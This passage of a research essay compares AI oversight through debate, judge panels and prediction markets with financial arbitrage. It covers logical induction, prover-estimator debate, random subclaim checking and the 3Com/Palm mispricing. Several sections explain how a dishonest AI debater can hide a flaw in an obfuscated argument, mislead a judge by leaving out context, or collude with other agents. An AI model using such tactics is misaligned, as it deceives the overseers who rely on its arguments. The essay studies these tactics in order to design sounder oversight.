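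In a panel, the members act as the noise traders, and a correct member may need several others to change their votes. This resembles the coordination problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, although a dissenting judge has no position to finance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of three to seven AI judges deliberate. In groups of a single model, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than mistaken minorities adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

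### When the truth arrives late or never

Existing prediction markets need an answer that somebody outside the market can verify, which *Evidence Markets* (2026) identifies as a limitation. A software test can settle a question about code in seconds, but a forecast may take ten years to settle, and nobody may ever establish whether a research plan was the best one available.

One substitute is to pay agents according to what their peers report. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) shows that such payments can reward honest reports if there are many informed agents who share the same prior beliefs and whose information is independent given the truth. The last condition is hard to meet with AI agents, because two models that learned the same misconception from the same data will confirm each other's reports. *Evidence Markets* adds that the guarantees do not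 fully apply when the same agents both trade and verify each other's evidence.

Delay can discourage correction even when the truth does arrive. As an invented illustration, suppose that a correct objection earns 1 if the judge accepts it, that the judge accepts it with probability 0.6, and that each round of waiting multiplies its value by 0.9. The discount could reflect a training rule that favours early rewards, or the chance that the debate ends first. With a verdict after one round, the objection is worth

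$$0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54,$$

and with a verdict after five rounds it is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.35.$$

If the effort of finding the flaw is valued at 0.4, the debater looks for it only in the first case. The search is worthwhile with a three-round wait but not with a four-round wait. A better judge can make up for the delay. With a five-round wait, the search is worthwhile if the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.68.

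*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where agents buy output from a language model and can spend effort verifying it. The more weight the agents give to future rewards, the more they verify.

### Why small inconsistencies are hardly worth correcting

Suppose that two separate markets quote a price $a$ for a claim and $b$ for its negation, and that both use the logarithmic market maker. In such a market, as Chen and colleagues explain, a trader who moves the price earns the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new price and the old one. Per unit of subsidy, moving the claim's price from $a$ to $p$ earns $\ln p - \ln a$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-a)$ if it is false. (The market that Begin and colleagues used, whose sponsor could lose at most 69 dollars, had a subsidy of 100 dollars.)

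A corrector moves the claim to $p$ and the negation to $1-p$, so that the prices add up to 1. The total profit is

$$\ln\frac{p}{a} + \ln\frac{p}{1-b} \quad\text{if the claim is true,}$$

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{1-a} + \ln\frac{1-p}{b} \quad\text{if it is false.}$$

Raising $p$ increases the first profit and reduces the second. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal, which happens when

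$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)b}}.$$

Substituting this value of $p$ gives the guaranteed profit:

$$G = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and uses it to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. If the quotes are 0.60 for the claim and 0.50 for its negation, the corrector moves them to about 0.55 and 0.45. The table gives the profit for this pair and for two pairs with smaller gaps. The last column is for a subsidy of 100 dollars.

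| Price of claim | Price of negation | Excess over 1 | Profit per unit of subsidy | Profit at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0102 | $1.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | $0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | $0.01 |

Halving the gap divides the profit by four. With a smaller gap, the corrector earns less on each ticket and can also trade fewer tickets before the prices are back in line. Near even odds, the profit is approximately the square of the gap. More generally, if $d = a + b - 1$ is the gap and the claim's probability is near $q$,

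$$G \approx \frac{d^2}{4q(1-q)}.$$

Correcting the same gap therefore earns more when the claim is very likely or very unlikely. Quotes of 0.06 and 0.95 add up to 1.01, as do quotes of 0.51 and 0.50, but correcting the first pair earns almost five times as much.

Any fixed cost of checking leaves small gaps uncorrected. If a check costs $c$ and the subsidy is $w$, a corrector near even odds profits only when the gap is larger than about $\sqrt{c/w}$. At a cost of 0.01 per unit of subsidy, gaps of up to ten percentage points remain. Reducing that to one point requires 100 times the subsidy or a hundredth of the cost per check. A cost that traders pay on each share, like the short-selling cost in the survey by Gromb and Vayanos, leaves smaller gaps. At 0.01 per share, the remaining gap is only 0.01.

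This result depends on the market maker's payment rule. A debate judge might award the whole win for exposing a tiny contradiction, which could make the band narrower than in a market, or might ignore it as trivial, which could make the band wider. In the usual panel, there is no incentive to expose a contradiction of any size.

### Why checking declines when errors become rare

The calculation above assumes that a corrector knows where to look. If most answers are fine, most checks find nothing. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which concerns ways to verify that someone trained a machine-learning model, calls this the "verifier's dilemma". If nobody cheats and verification costs anything, a verifier does best by reporting success without checking. For any fixed rewards, checking stops being worthwhile when cheating is rare enough. For example, if a check costs 0.05 and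 catching an error earns 1, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of answers are wrong. Mutual correction might therefore reduce the error rate to about 5% and no further.

An AI evaluator may not respond to these incentives. A model instructed to check every answer may do so whether or not checking is worthwhile, so the designer bears the cost and has to decide whether it is justified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that each extra judge adds expense and delay, which is worthwhile only if the wrong decisions it prevents would have cost more. If the members of a larger panel all make the same mistakes, the extra judges add expense without correcting the answer.

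One remedy is to plant errors. *It Takes Two* (2024), on verification in blockchains, describes earlier schemes that insert invalid items so that verifiers always have something to find. The designer of an oversight scheme can do the same, although stock exchanges do not normally plant mispricings to keep arbitrageurs alert.

### What a designer can do that a financial market cannot

A designer can also pay correctors before settlement. A Dutch book wins in every outcome, so an overseer can credit its guaranteed profit immediately. Andrews and Sarkar measured the arbitrage profit in forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found about 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked. Immediate payment largely removes the settlement problem for contradictions, but not for coherent errors.

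Correctors that run out of money are also easier to help in an AI market than in finance. Gromb and Vayanos discuss taxing arbitrageurs in good times and subsidising them in bad times, which is politically and practically difficult. The sponsor of an AI market can give every agent a new budget for each question, but agents with a good record then have no more influence than agents with a bad one.

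Designers also control how they question a model. Asking about related events in separate sessions exposes contradictions, because the model can't adjust each answer to match the others. Asking about them all together can remove those contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 next-day events in one query, incoherence fell almost to zero. Asking about each event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but asking about pairs of events with looser logical links produced more incoherence than asking about each event separately. Averaging repeated answers helped little, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts, so a panel of copies of this model would have had almost no disagreement to average out.

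Some market makers remove contradictions themselves. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021) considers an interval that costs 0.5 while the two smaller intervals that make it up cost 0.6 together. The market maker buys the first, sells the other two and passes the gain to the trader, without raising the sponsor's maximum loss. This works only for logical links the designer has built in. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) replayed trades from Predictalot, a sports prediction market, through one such market maker and another that also removes subtler contradictions. The two differed very little until 16 games had settled.

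A designer can build the arbitrageur into training. Dragonevskiy penalised a language model by the profit that an adversarial trader could make against its answers, which cut the incoherence between claims and their negations about a hundredfold. But half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which can be perfectly coherent. Adding a reward for calibration, so that probabilities match how often claims turn out to be true, fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler version without training, in which a program arbitrages a model's forecasts against each other and reports the corrected figures. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Artificial correctors therefore seem to fix mainly the contradictions they are designed to detect.

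### Correctors that resemble the systems they correct

In the finance models, arbitrageurs know things that noise traders don't. AI correctors may have learned from the same data as the systems they correct, or may be copies of them, and a market gives them no reason to bet against a mistake they share. Debate is less vulnerable to shared mistakes because its rules can assign a copy to the opposing side and reward it for finding flaws in a position it would otherwise accept. Both debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment, for example, were instances of Claude Opus 4.5. But a copy assigned to the opposing side still lacks any knowledge that the model lacks.

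The more serious problem for debate is probably that the judge both sets the "price" and pays the reward. In finance, noise traders can move the price for a while, but the asset's dividends or final value eventually pay the arbitrageur. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how the judge's double role can favour misleading information. In one of their examples, a striking fact raises an evaluator's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 40%, while the same fact in context raises it only to 20%. If the evaluator pays for the immediate change in the estimate, the seller earns more by leaving out the context. Their scheme instead calculates rewards at the end, after other agents have had a chance to supply what is missing. They also warn that a fixed number of agents could collude, because the game is not zero-sum, so they allow more agents to join and challenge the earlier ones.

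### Predictions

If the comparison with finance is sound, several things should be visible in market records and in experiments on AI oversight.

1. Large inconsistencies should disappear sooner than small ones. In logarithmic markets near even odds, four times the subsidy should halve the largest gap that survives, if the cost of checking stays the same.

2. With the same models, markets and debates should leave fewer contradictions than panels.

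3. The benefit of debate should depend heavily on the judge. More skilful debaters should help little, and may do harm, on questions where the judge's bias favours the wrong side.

4. Adding copies of one model to a panel should achieve almost nothing. Adding different models should help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

5. Agents should check less when rewards come late or errors are rare. Planted errors should bring checking back, and immediate payment for contradictions should improve coherence more than accuracy.

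## Debate theory and flaws that neither side can locate

Even with plenty of money, a good judge and immediate payment, a corrector still has to find the inconsistency. When many claims are logically connected, the search can take more computation than any trader or debater has. This problem affects both betting markets and debates, but according to recent theory, an opponent can defeat some arguments without knowing where the flaw is.

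### Contradictions that are expensive to find

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three particular genes. Each gene turns up in 60% of patients. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the whole set is incoherent. If every patient has at least two of the genes, the three percentages must add up to at least 200, and they add up to 180. A bettor can exploit this by buying a ticket on each gene from the doctor for 60 cents, which pays a dollar if the patient has that gene. For each pair of genes, the bettor also sells the doctor a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient has at least one of the two. The doctor is certain that the patient does, so he pays a full dollar for it. The bettor gains at least 20 cents whichever genes the patient has.

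Three genes allow eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand, but fifty allow about a quadrillion. Programs can avoid listing every combination, but none is known to be fast in every case.

Coherence is also easier to prove than incoherence. Finger cites a theorem that any coherent list of $k$ probabilities fits a distribution that uses at most $k+1$ of the possible outcomes. Anyone who has found such a distribution can quickly show that the list is coherent. Nobody knows a comparably short form of proof that works for every incoherent list. A corrector can write down the stakes of a Dutch book in a few lines, but a judge may have to check a huge number of outcomes to confirm that the bets win in all of them.

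A market maker could avoid contradictions by deriving every price from a single probability distribution, as the logarithmic market maker does in principle. Chen and colleagues prove that calculating such prices is often #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle. Counting them can be hard even when finding one is easy. The result holds even if traders can bet only that a horse finishes in a certain position, only that one horse beats another, or only that at least one of two events happens.

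The proof for the either-or bets shows why prices are hard to calculate. With $N$ events there are $2^N$ outcomes. The market maker gives each outcome a weight that grows with the number of tickets that would pay in it, and a ticket's price is the share of the total weight on outcomes where it pays. Suppose traders buy enough tickets on each of $k$ either-or claims to multiply the weight of every outcome that satisfies the claim by $2^N$. An outcome that satisfies all $k$ claims then weighs $2^{kN}$, and any other outcome weighs at most $2^{(k-1)N}$. The other outcomes are too few for their combined weight to match that of even one outcome that satisfies every claim. Anyone who could calculate the prices could therefore count the outcomes that satisfy all the claims, which is a #P-hard problem.

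These results concern the worst case, and some families of bets are easy to price. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient method for bets on how far each team gets in a knockout tournament. For bets on finishing positions, they offer an approximation that tracks $n^2$ numbers for $n$ horses instead of every possible finishing order, which for ten horses means 100 numbers instead of 3.6 million. However, *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves the same hardness for a wider class of market makers, beyond those that use the logarithmic formula. Hanson proposes linking several market makers by arbitrage, but this leaves the computation to the traders, who have no faster algorithm.

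### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit

De Finetti's theorem takes no account of what a bettor can compute. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is sensible for a person who hasn't calculated the digit, but it is incoherent because arithmetic determines the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that under de Finetti's rules, a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor does not know can make a Dutch book, so only a bettor who knows every logical truth is safe. The same group's longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proposes a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet.

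In their setting, a reasoner publishes daily prices for tickets on sentences in a formal language such as that of arithmetic. A ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, and each trader must be a program that chooses its trades in time polynomial in the number of days elapsed. A trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader exploits its prices.

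For example, a price that swings forever between 40 and 60 cents is exploitable. A trader can buy one ticket each time the price is low and sell it when the price is high, gaining 20 cents per swing and never holding more than one ticket. A trader that bought ten tickets in the first swing, a hundred in the next and then a thousand would not count as exploiting the price, because its possible losses would grow without limit too.

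Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by having the reasoner set prices against all efficient traders at once. Their algorithm lists the trading programs, limits each one's budget, and gives less weight to programs further down the list. Every day it searches for prices at which this weighted mixture of traders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The resulting prices become fully coherent in the limit. They also come to reflect efficiently recognisable patterns, often long before the theorem prover settles the individual cases. For instance, if a program can easily list pairs of mutually exclusive claims, the prices gradually become consistent with that exclusivity.

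But the standard allows any finite profit, and thus any finite number of mistakes, and no one can calculate when a given mistake will end. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable sentence and any level of confidence, a day after which the price stays above that level. The price of an unprovable sentence never approaches a full dollar, so one could determine whether any sentence is provable by checking its price on the right day. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute the day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

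### Debates that narrow down to one step

A debater who already knows where an argument goes wrong can spare the judge most of this work. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with little computing time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between two debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In a debate about a long calculation, one side states the final result and the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent chooses which half to examine. Repeating this narrows a million-step calculation to a single step in 20 rounds, and the judge checks only that step.

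Barnes and colleagues illustrate this kind of recursion with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater disputes the part of the argument that says five of them are at or below 10, since only four are. The dishonest debater then splits that range at 5 and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The judge now only has to decide whether this last claim is true.

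The answer depends on whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the range and the claim is false. If it does, the claim is true, but the argument counts 5 twice, once in each part. A dishonest debater who can choose the meaning after seeing the objection can evade it in either case. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this by letting the opponent question copies of the debater from the moment it made the statement, which don't know which part of the argument was attacked later. The opponent can then either learn from consistent answers which part to attack or expose the debater by showing that its answers conflict.

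In experiments with human debaters, ambiguity of this kind caused trouble even in simple physics. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. This is true if "its" refers to the ice alone, but the spill depends on the total displacement of the ice and air, which does not increase. The honest debater struggled to explain this within a small word limit.

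In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The full state of a very large calculation may be too long for the judge to read, so a debater can only describe it vaguely. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask about single bits of that state, and the debater has to answer as if it had written down the whole calculation in advance. The proof assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers, which is reasonable for two copies of one model.

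Cross-examination catches a debater who contradicts itself, but a debater who sticks to one consistent, wrong argument loses only if the opponent can find the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

The debate theorems for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find any flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that human debaters often could not. They call an argument obfuscated if both sides know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can identify the faulty step.

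Suppose two AIs debate whether a number is prime, and it is actually the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on this. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten intervals. It then asserts that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten assertions is false, but the honest debater can't tell which to challenge without factoring the number. If it guesses, it has a one in ten chance of picking the right interval. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen interval into ten again, and after six rounds the chance that every guess was right is one in a million.

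An honest debater in this position can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a correct argument. When the honest side presents a proof that the quick test works, the dishonest side can say that one of the steps must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

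Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since an honest debater could probably explain that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. They worry more about a general method. To argue for any false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, then claims that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false. Otherwise, the first is false. Exactly one claim is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater can defend both claims in the same way with new statements, which produces four claims, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. Only one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

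As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics question they had been studying, a debater could build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The honest arguments were no easier to recognise. Some had around 30 steps even when only partly written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step before they could side with the honest debater. An experienced physicist may sense that one way of dividing up a problem is suspicious, but this feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate.

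They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could also verify with that power, so the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and let a checker read it. A later proposal, "doubly-efficient debate", requires the debaters to write everything out. It works, but it gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of a very large argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

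Prover-estimator debate is still recursive but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a "prover" answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An "estimator" assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

The debate has $d$ levels, and each claim has $q$ subclaims. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for deriving a claim from its subclaims, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true". A factor $r < 1$ makes early rewards smaller than later ones. The debate runs as follows.

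1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.

2. A trusted random device draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns $r^{d+1}$.

3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. It also divides the claim into subclaims.

4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

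5. The random device draws one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. At level $k$ the prover gains, and the estimator loses,

$$r^k\,a\,(m-\hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and $m$ is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The prover's call $a$ is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

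6. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new $\hat p$, and steps 3 to 5 repeat one level down.

7. At the bottom, the prover again says whether $\hat p$ is too low or too high, and a human verdict on the last subclaim takes the place of $m$. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this verdict, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the path that the debate took.

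Step 5 resembles an arbitrage trade, in which a trader buys a claim at its old price and sells it at the price implied by its parts. The prover gains on average if the estimator's new probabilities imply a different probability for the claim than the estimator gave before. Unlike an ordinary arbitrageur, the prover must choose the direction of the trade before it sees the new probabilities.

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the quick test and gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime. When the prover lists ten intervals, the estimator replies that exactly one of the ten assertions is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each assertion therefore has a 0.9 probability of being true. Every combination the random device can draw contains one false assertion, so the verdict is always "not prime". This agrees with the estimator's first answer, and the prover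 earns nothing.

The prover now picks an interval. It probably contains no factor, so the estimator's 0.9 is too low by only 0.1. In general, a prover that hides one flaw among $q$ subclaims leaves the estimator wrong by only $1/q$ on a subclaim without the flaw. If the prover divides the interval again, the error falls to about $1/q^2$. After six rounds with ten intervals each, the estimate is 0.999999. If the debate ends there, the prover almost always earns a millionth of a point by calling the estimate too low. About once in a million debates, the prover has picked the interval with the factor and loses almost a full point. These gains and losses average out to zero.

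### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

The estimator can also doubt a correct argument. Suppose an honest prover presents a valid proof with 99 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest estimator can reply that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every step then gets a probability of about 0.99, which is off by only 0.01, but together these figures imply that the proof fails. The prover could earn only about 0.01 by picking a step and having the judge confirm it. An honest estimator would give the same figures for an obfuscated argument with 99 steps. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

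Correct arguments succeed only if they are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold for every $\varepsilon$ and however the errors depend on one another. The 99-step proof has $\rho = 99$. If the conclusion depends on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, $\rho$ is only about 4. Reversing that majority requires a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong at the same time, so an estimator who is sure that the majority is wrong must give at least one supporting study a probability of at least about 0.25 of being wrong.

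An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's unconditional probability. This fits the protocol, because the debate continues with one subclaim and carries over only that subclaim's probability.

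The protocol sets $r = 1/\rho$ so that the estimator loses more later by lying than it gains at the start. Consider a debate with one level, $\rho = 4$ and a true claim based on a majority of studies. The prover correctly answers yes, and the estimator dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0.2. The estimator gains 0.05 because this lowers the prover's expected first reward from 0.0625 to 0.0125. The estimator must then give probabilities for the studies. If these are honest, they imply that the claim is certain, and the prover earns $\tfrac14 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ for having called the first figure too low. If they are consistent with the lie, stability forces an error of at least 0.2 on some study. The prover picks that study and again earns at least 0.2, this time from the human verdict.

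The main theorem has one part for an honest prover and another for an honest estimator. The first part, called completeness, covers a prover who can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims correctly. Such a prover can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computing power the estimator has. The other part, called soundness, covers every prover, including those who use unstable or obfuscated arguments. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator of limited size holds its average payoff to

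$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that can be made as small as desired if the estimator is allowed more computation. Stability therefore limits which correct answers the method can confirm, but a failure of stability does not help a dishonest prover.

Soundness depends on a property called indistinguishability. On average over many questions, the prover must be unable to tell answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities apart from the true answers, though the probabilities need not match the truth on any particular question. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test built from the prover's own strategy separates the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to pass it. The number of adjustments doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.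 But nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, so anyone who trains debaters has to hope that training finds one.

The estimator may also have to be very large. The bound on its size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, because the estimator assigns probabilities to every combination of subclaims. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and with 99 it has 90 digits. The bound may be pessimistic, but the paper treats $q$ as a small constant, which fits poorly with arguments that are stable because they draw on many studies.

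The theorem also covers only the average over a set of questions, and it requires a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds. In training, the estimator would need several updates for each update of the prover.

### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. The prover again divides its claim into subclaims, but now it states an answer to each, and these answers must imply the claim. If a challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the lowest level, a human judge checks the prover's answer.

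The challenger measures sensitivity with a quantity from the study of algorithms called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a "sensitive block" if reversing all the answers in it would reverse the conclusion. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

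$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

If the prover's conclusion is wrong, its false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The challenger picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the total weight is at most $\rho$, the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, without knowing or judging which answers are false.

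Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding one that doesn't. With exactly two thirds of a large number of studies in favour, $\rho$ is 4. If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study is enough to make the claim fail, so $\rho$ is 50 and the challenger may have to check all 50.

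Fractional block sensitivity equals $\rho$ in the corrected definition of stability, so the two protocols handle the same class of arguments. The chance of following a lie down all $d$ levels is at least $\rho^{-d}$, and the number of debates needed to catch it is on the order of $\rho^d$. The table gives the number of debates for three levels with 99 subclaims per claim. Checking the whole argument would require examining $99^3 = 970{,}299$ subclaims at the lowest level.

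| Argument at each level | $\rho$ | Debates needed, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, two thirds in favour | 4 | 64 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims must hold | 99 | 970,299 |

When $\rho = 4$, running 64 debates catches a lie about 63% of the time, and running 300 catches one about 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for each individual question, however the prover lies. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect a dominant-strategy equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

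The theorems treat the human verdict at the bottom of a debate as correct by definition. This matters more when an overseer repeats the debate many times. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims at random, an honest prover would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. The overseer would then have to compare how often provers lose, instead of rejecting a prover after one loss. If the judge always misjudges the same kind of subclaim, repeating the debate doesn't help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists such systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

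### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They consider a checker that can see the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest helper and can put $m$ questions to the human judge. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, some set of changes to the lowest-level answers reverses the conclusion, but the checker notices it with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. This is because a checker with few questions must leave some sensitive block almost unexamined, however it chooses them. To be right 95% of the time in both cases with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, it needs at least 58 questions, close to the 64 in the table.

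The bound assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different and that human judgment is a black box that the protocol can consult only by asking questions. Some proof systems in computer science get past such limits by using the structure of the program they are checking. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would require reading the "code" that produces it. They leave open whether some milder assumption would help. A challenger that can solve the same problems as the prover might also exploit the prover's computational limits, but nobody has yet designed a protocol that does this.

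The most practical alternative may be to avoid debating arguments that depend on every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would cover mathematics and some software, but not a long chain of informal reasoning about a plan or policy, where each step is a matter of judgment and one mistake can invalidate the conclusion.

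### Consistency as far as an opponent can check

Logical induction and prover-estimator debate replace coherence, which requires that no Dutch book exist, with the weaker requirement that no opponent with limited computing power can profit. A price of 10% for a distant digit of π meets this requirement among traders who can't calculate the digit. An estimator's probability of 0.9 for each of ten intervals meets it against a prover who can't factor the number. In both cases the probabilities are a reasonable summary of ignorance, although a more powerful opponent could make a sure profit from them.

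The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the opponent. If the debaters are copies of one model, each can check the other about as far as it can check itself, so contradictions that take more computation to find can survive even perfect play. The protocol of Li and colleagues relies less on the challenger's knowledge because it checks subclaims at random instead of searching for a flaw. But it is efficient only when a false conclusion requires many false subclaims, so that a random check has a good chance of finding one.

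## The record of stock, bond and currency markets

Financial markets offer decades of evidence on how long contradictory prices persist when traders could profit by removing them. The most useful cases involve two claims on the same cash flows, because most other alleged mispricings depend on a theory of what an asset is worth. If oil shares look cheap relative to technology shares, a trader can buy the first and short the second, but the oil shares may be cheap for a good reason the trader has overlooked. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, call this "bad-model risk". Researchers face the same difficulty, which the economist Eugene Fama named the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether prices are right also tests the model that defines the right price, so a failed test could mean that either the prices or the model is wrong.

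Part of a company should not cost more than the whole, and anyone can see this without a model. Similarly, probabilities of 51% for rain and 51% for no rain are incoherent whatever the actual chance of rain.

### 3Com and Palm

In March 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm cost \$95.06 and 3Com cost \$81.81. The implied value of the rest of 3Com, per share, was

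$$81.81 - 1.525 \times 95.06 = 81.81 - 144.97 = -63.16 \text{ dollars.}$$

For the whole company this came to about minus \$22 billion, although 3Com's other businesses were profitable and it held more than \$10 a share in cash and securities.

In theory, a trader could buy 200 shares of 3Com for \$16,362 and sell 305 borrowed Palm shares for \$28,993. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader would receive 305 of them and return them to the lender. That would leave the trader with \$12,631 and 200 shares in the rest of 3Com.

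Traders had trouble exploiting the mispricing because Palm shares were hard to borrow. Few were on the market, and the brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it immediately after the sale. Lamont and Thaler infer from option prices that short-selling remained extremely expensive, so they doubt that traders missed an easy profit. They point out that such a market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can make money from its errors, and still have very wrong prices.

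Short-selling costs explain why arbitrageurs did not push Palm's price down, but not why anyone bought Palm at that price. At the peak, investors held \$2.5 billion of Palm shares that they could have acquired more cheaply by buying 3Com. Any of them could have sold Palm and bought 3Com without borrowing anything. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the contradiction the next day. Their coverage also makes it hard to attribute the price to the kind of waiting that Abreu and Brunnermeier describe, which depends on traders not knowing what others know.

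The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for 47 trading days. It turned positive when 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved the plan and set a date for handing out the shares. The same happened at Creative Computers, another company in the study, after 113 trading days.

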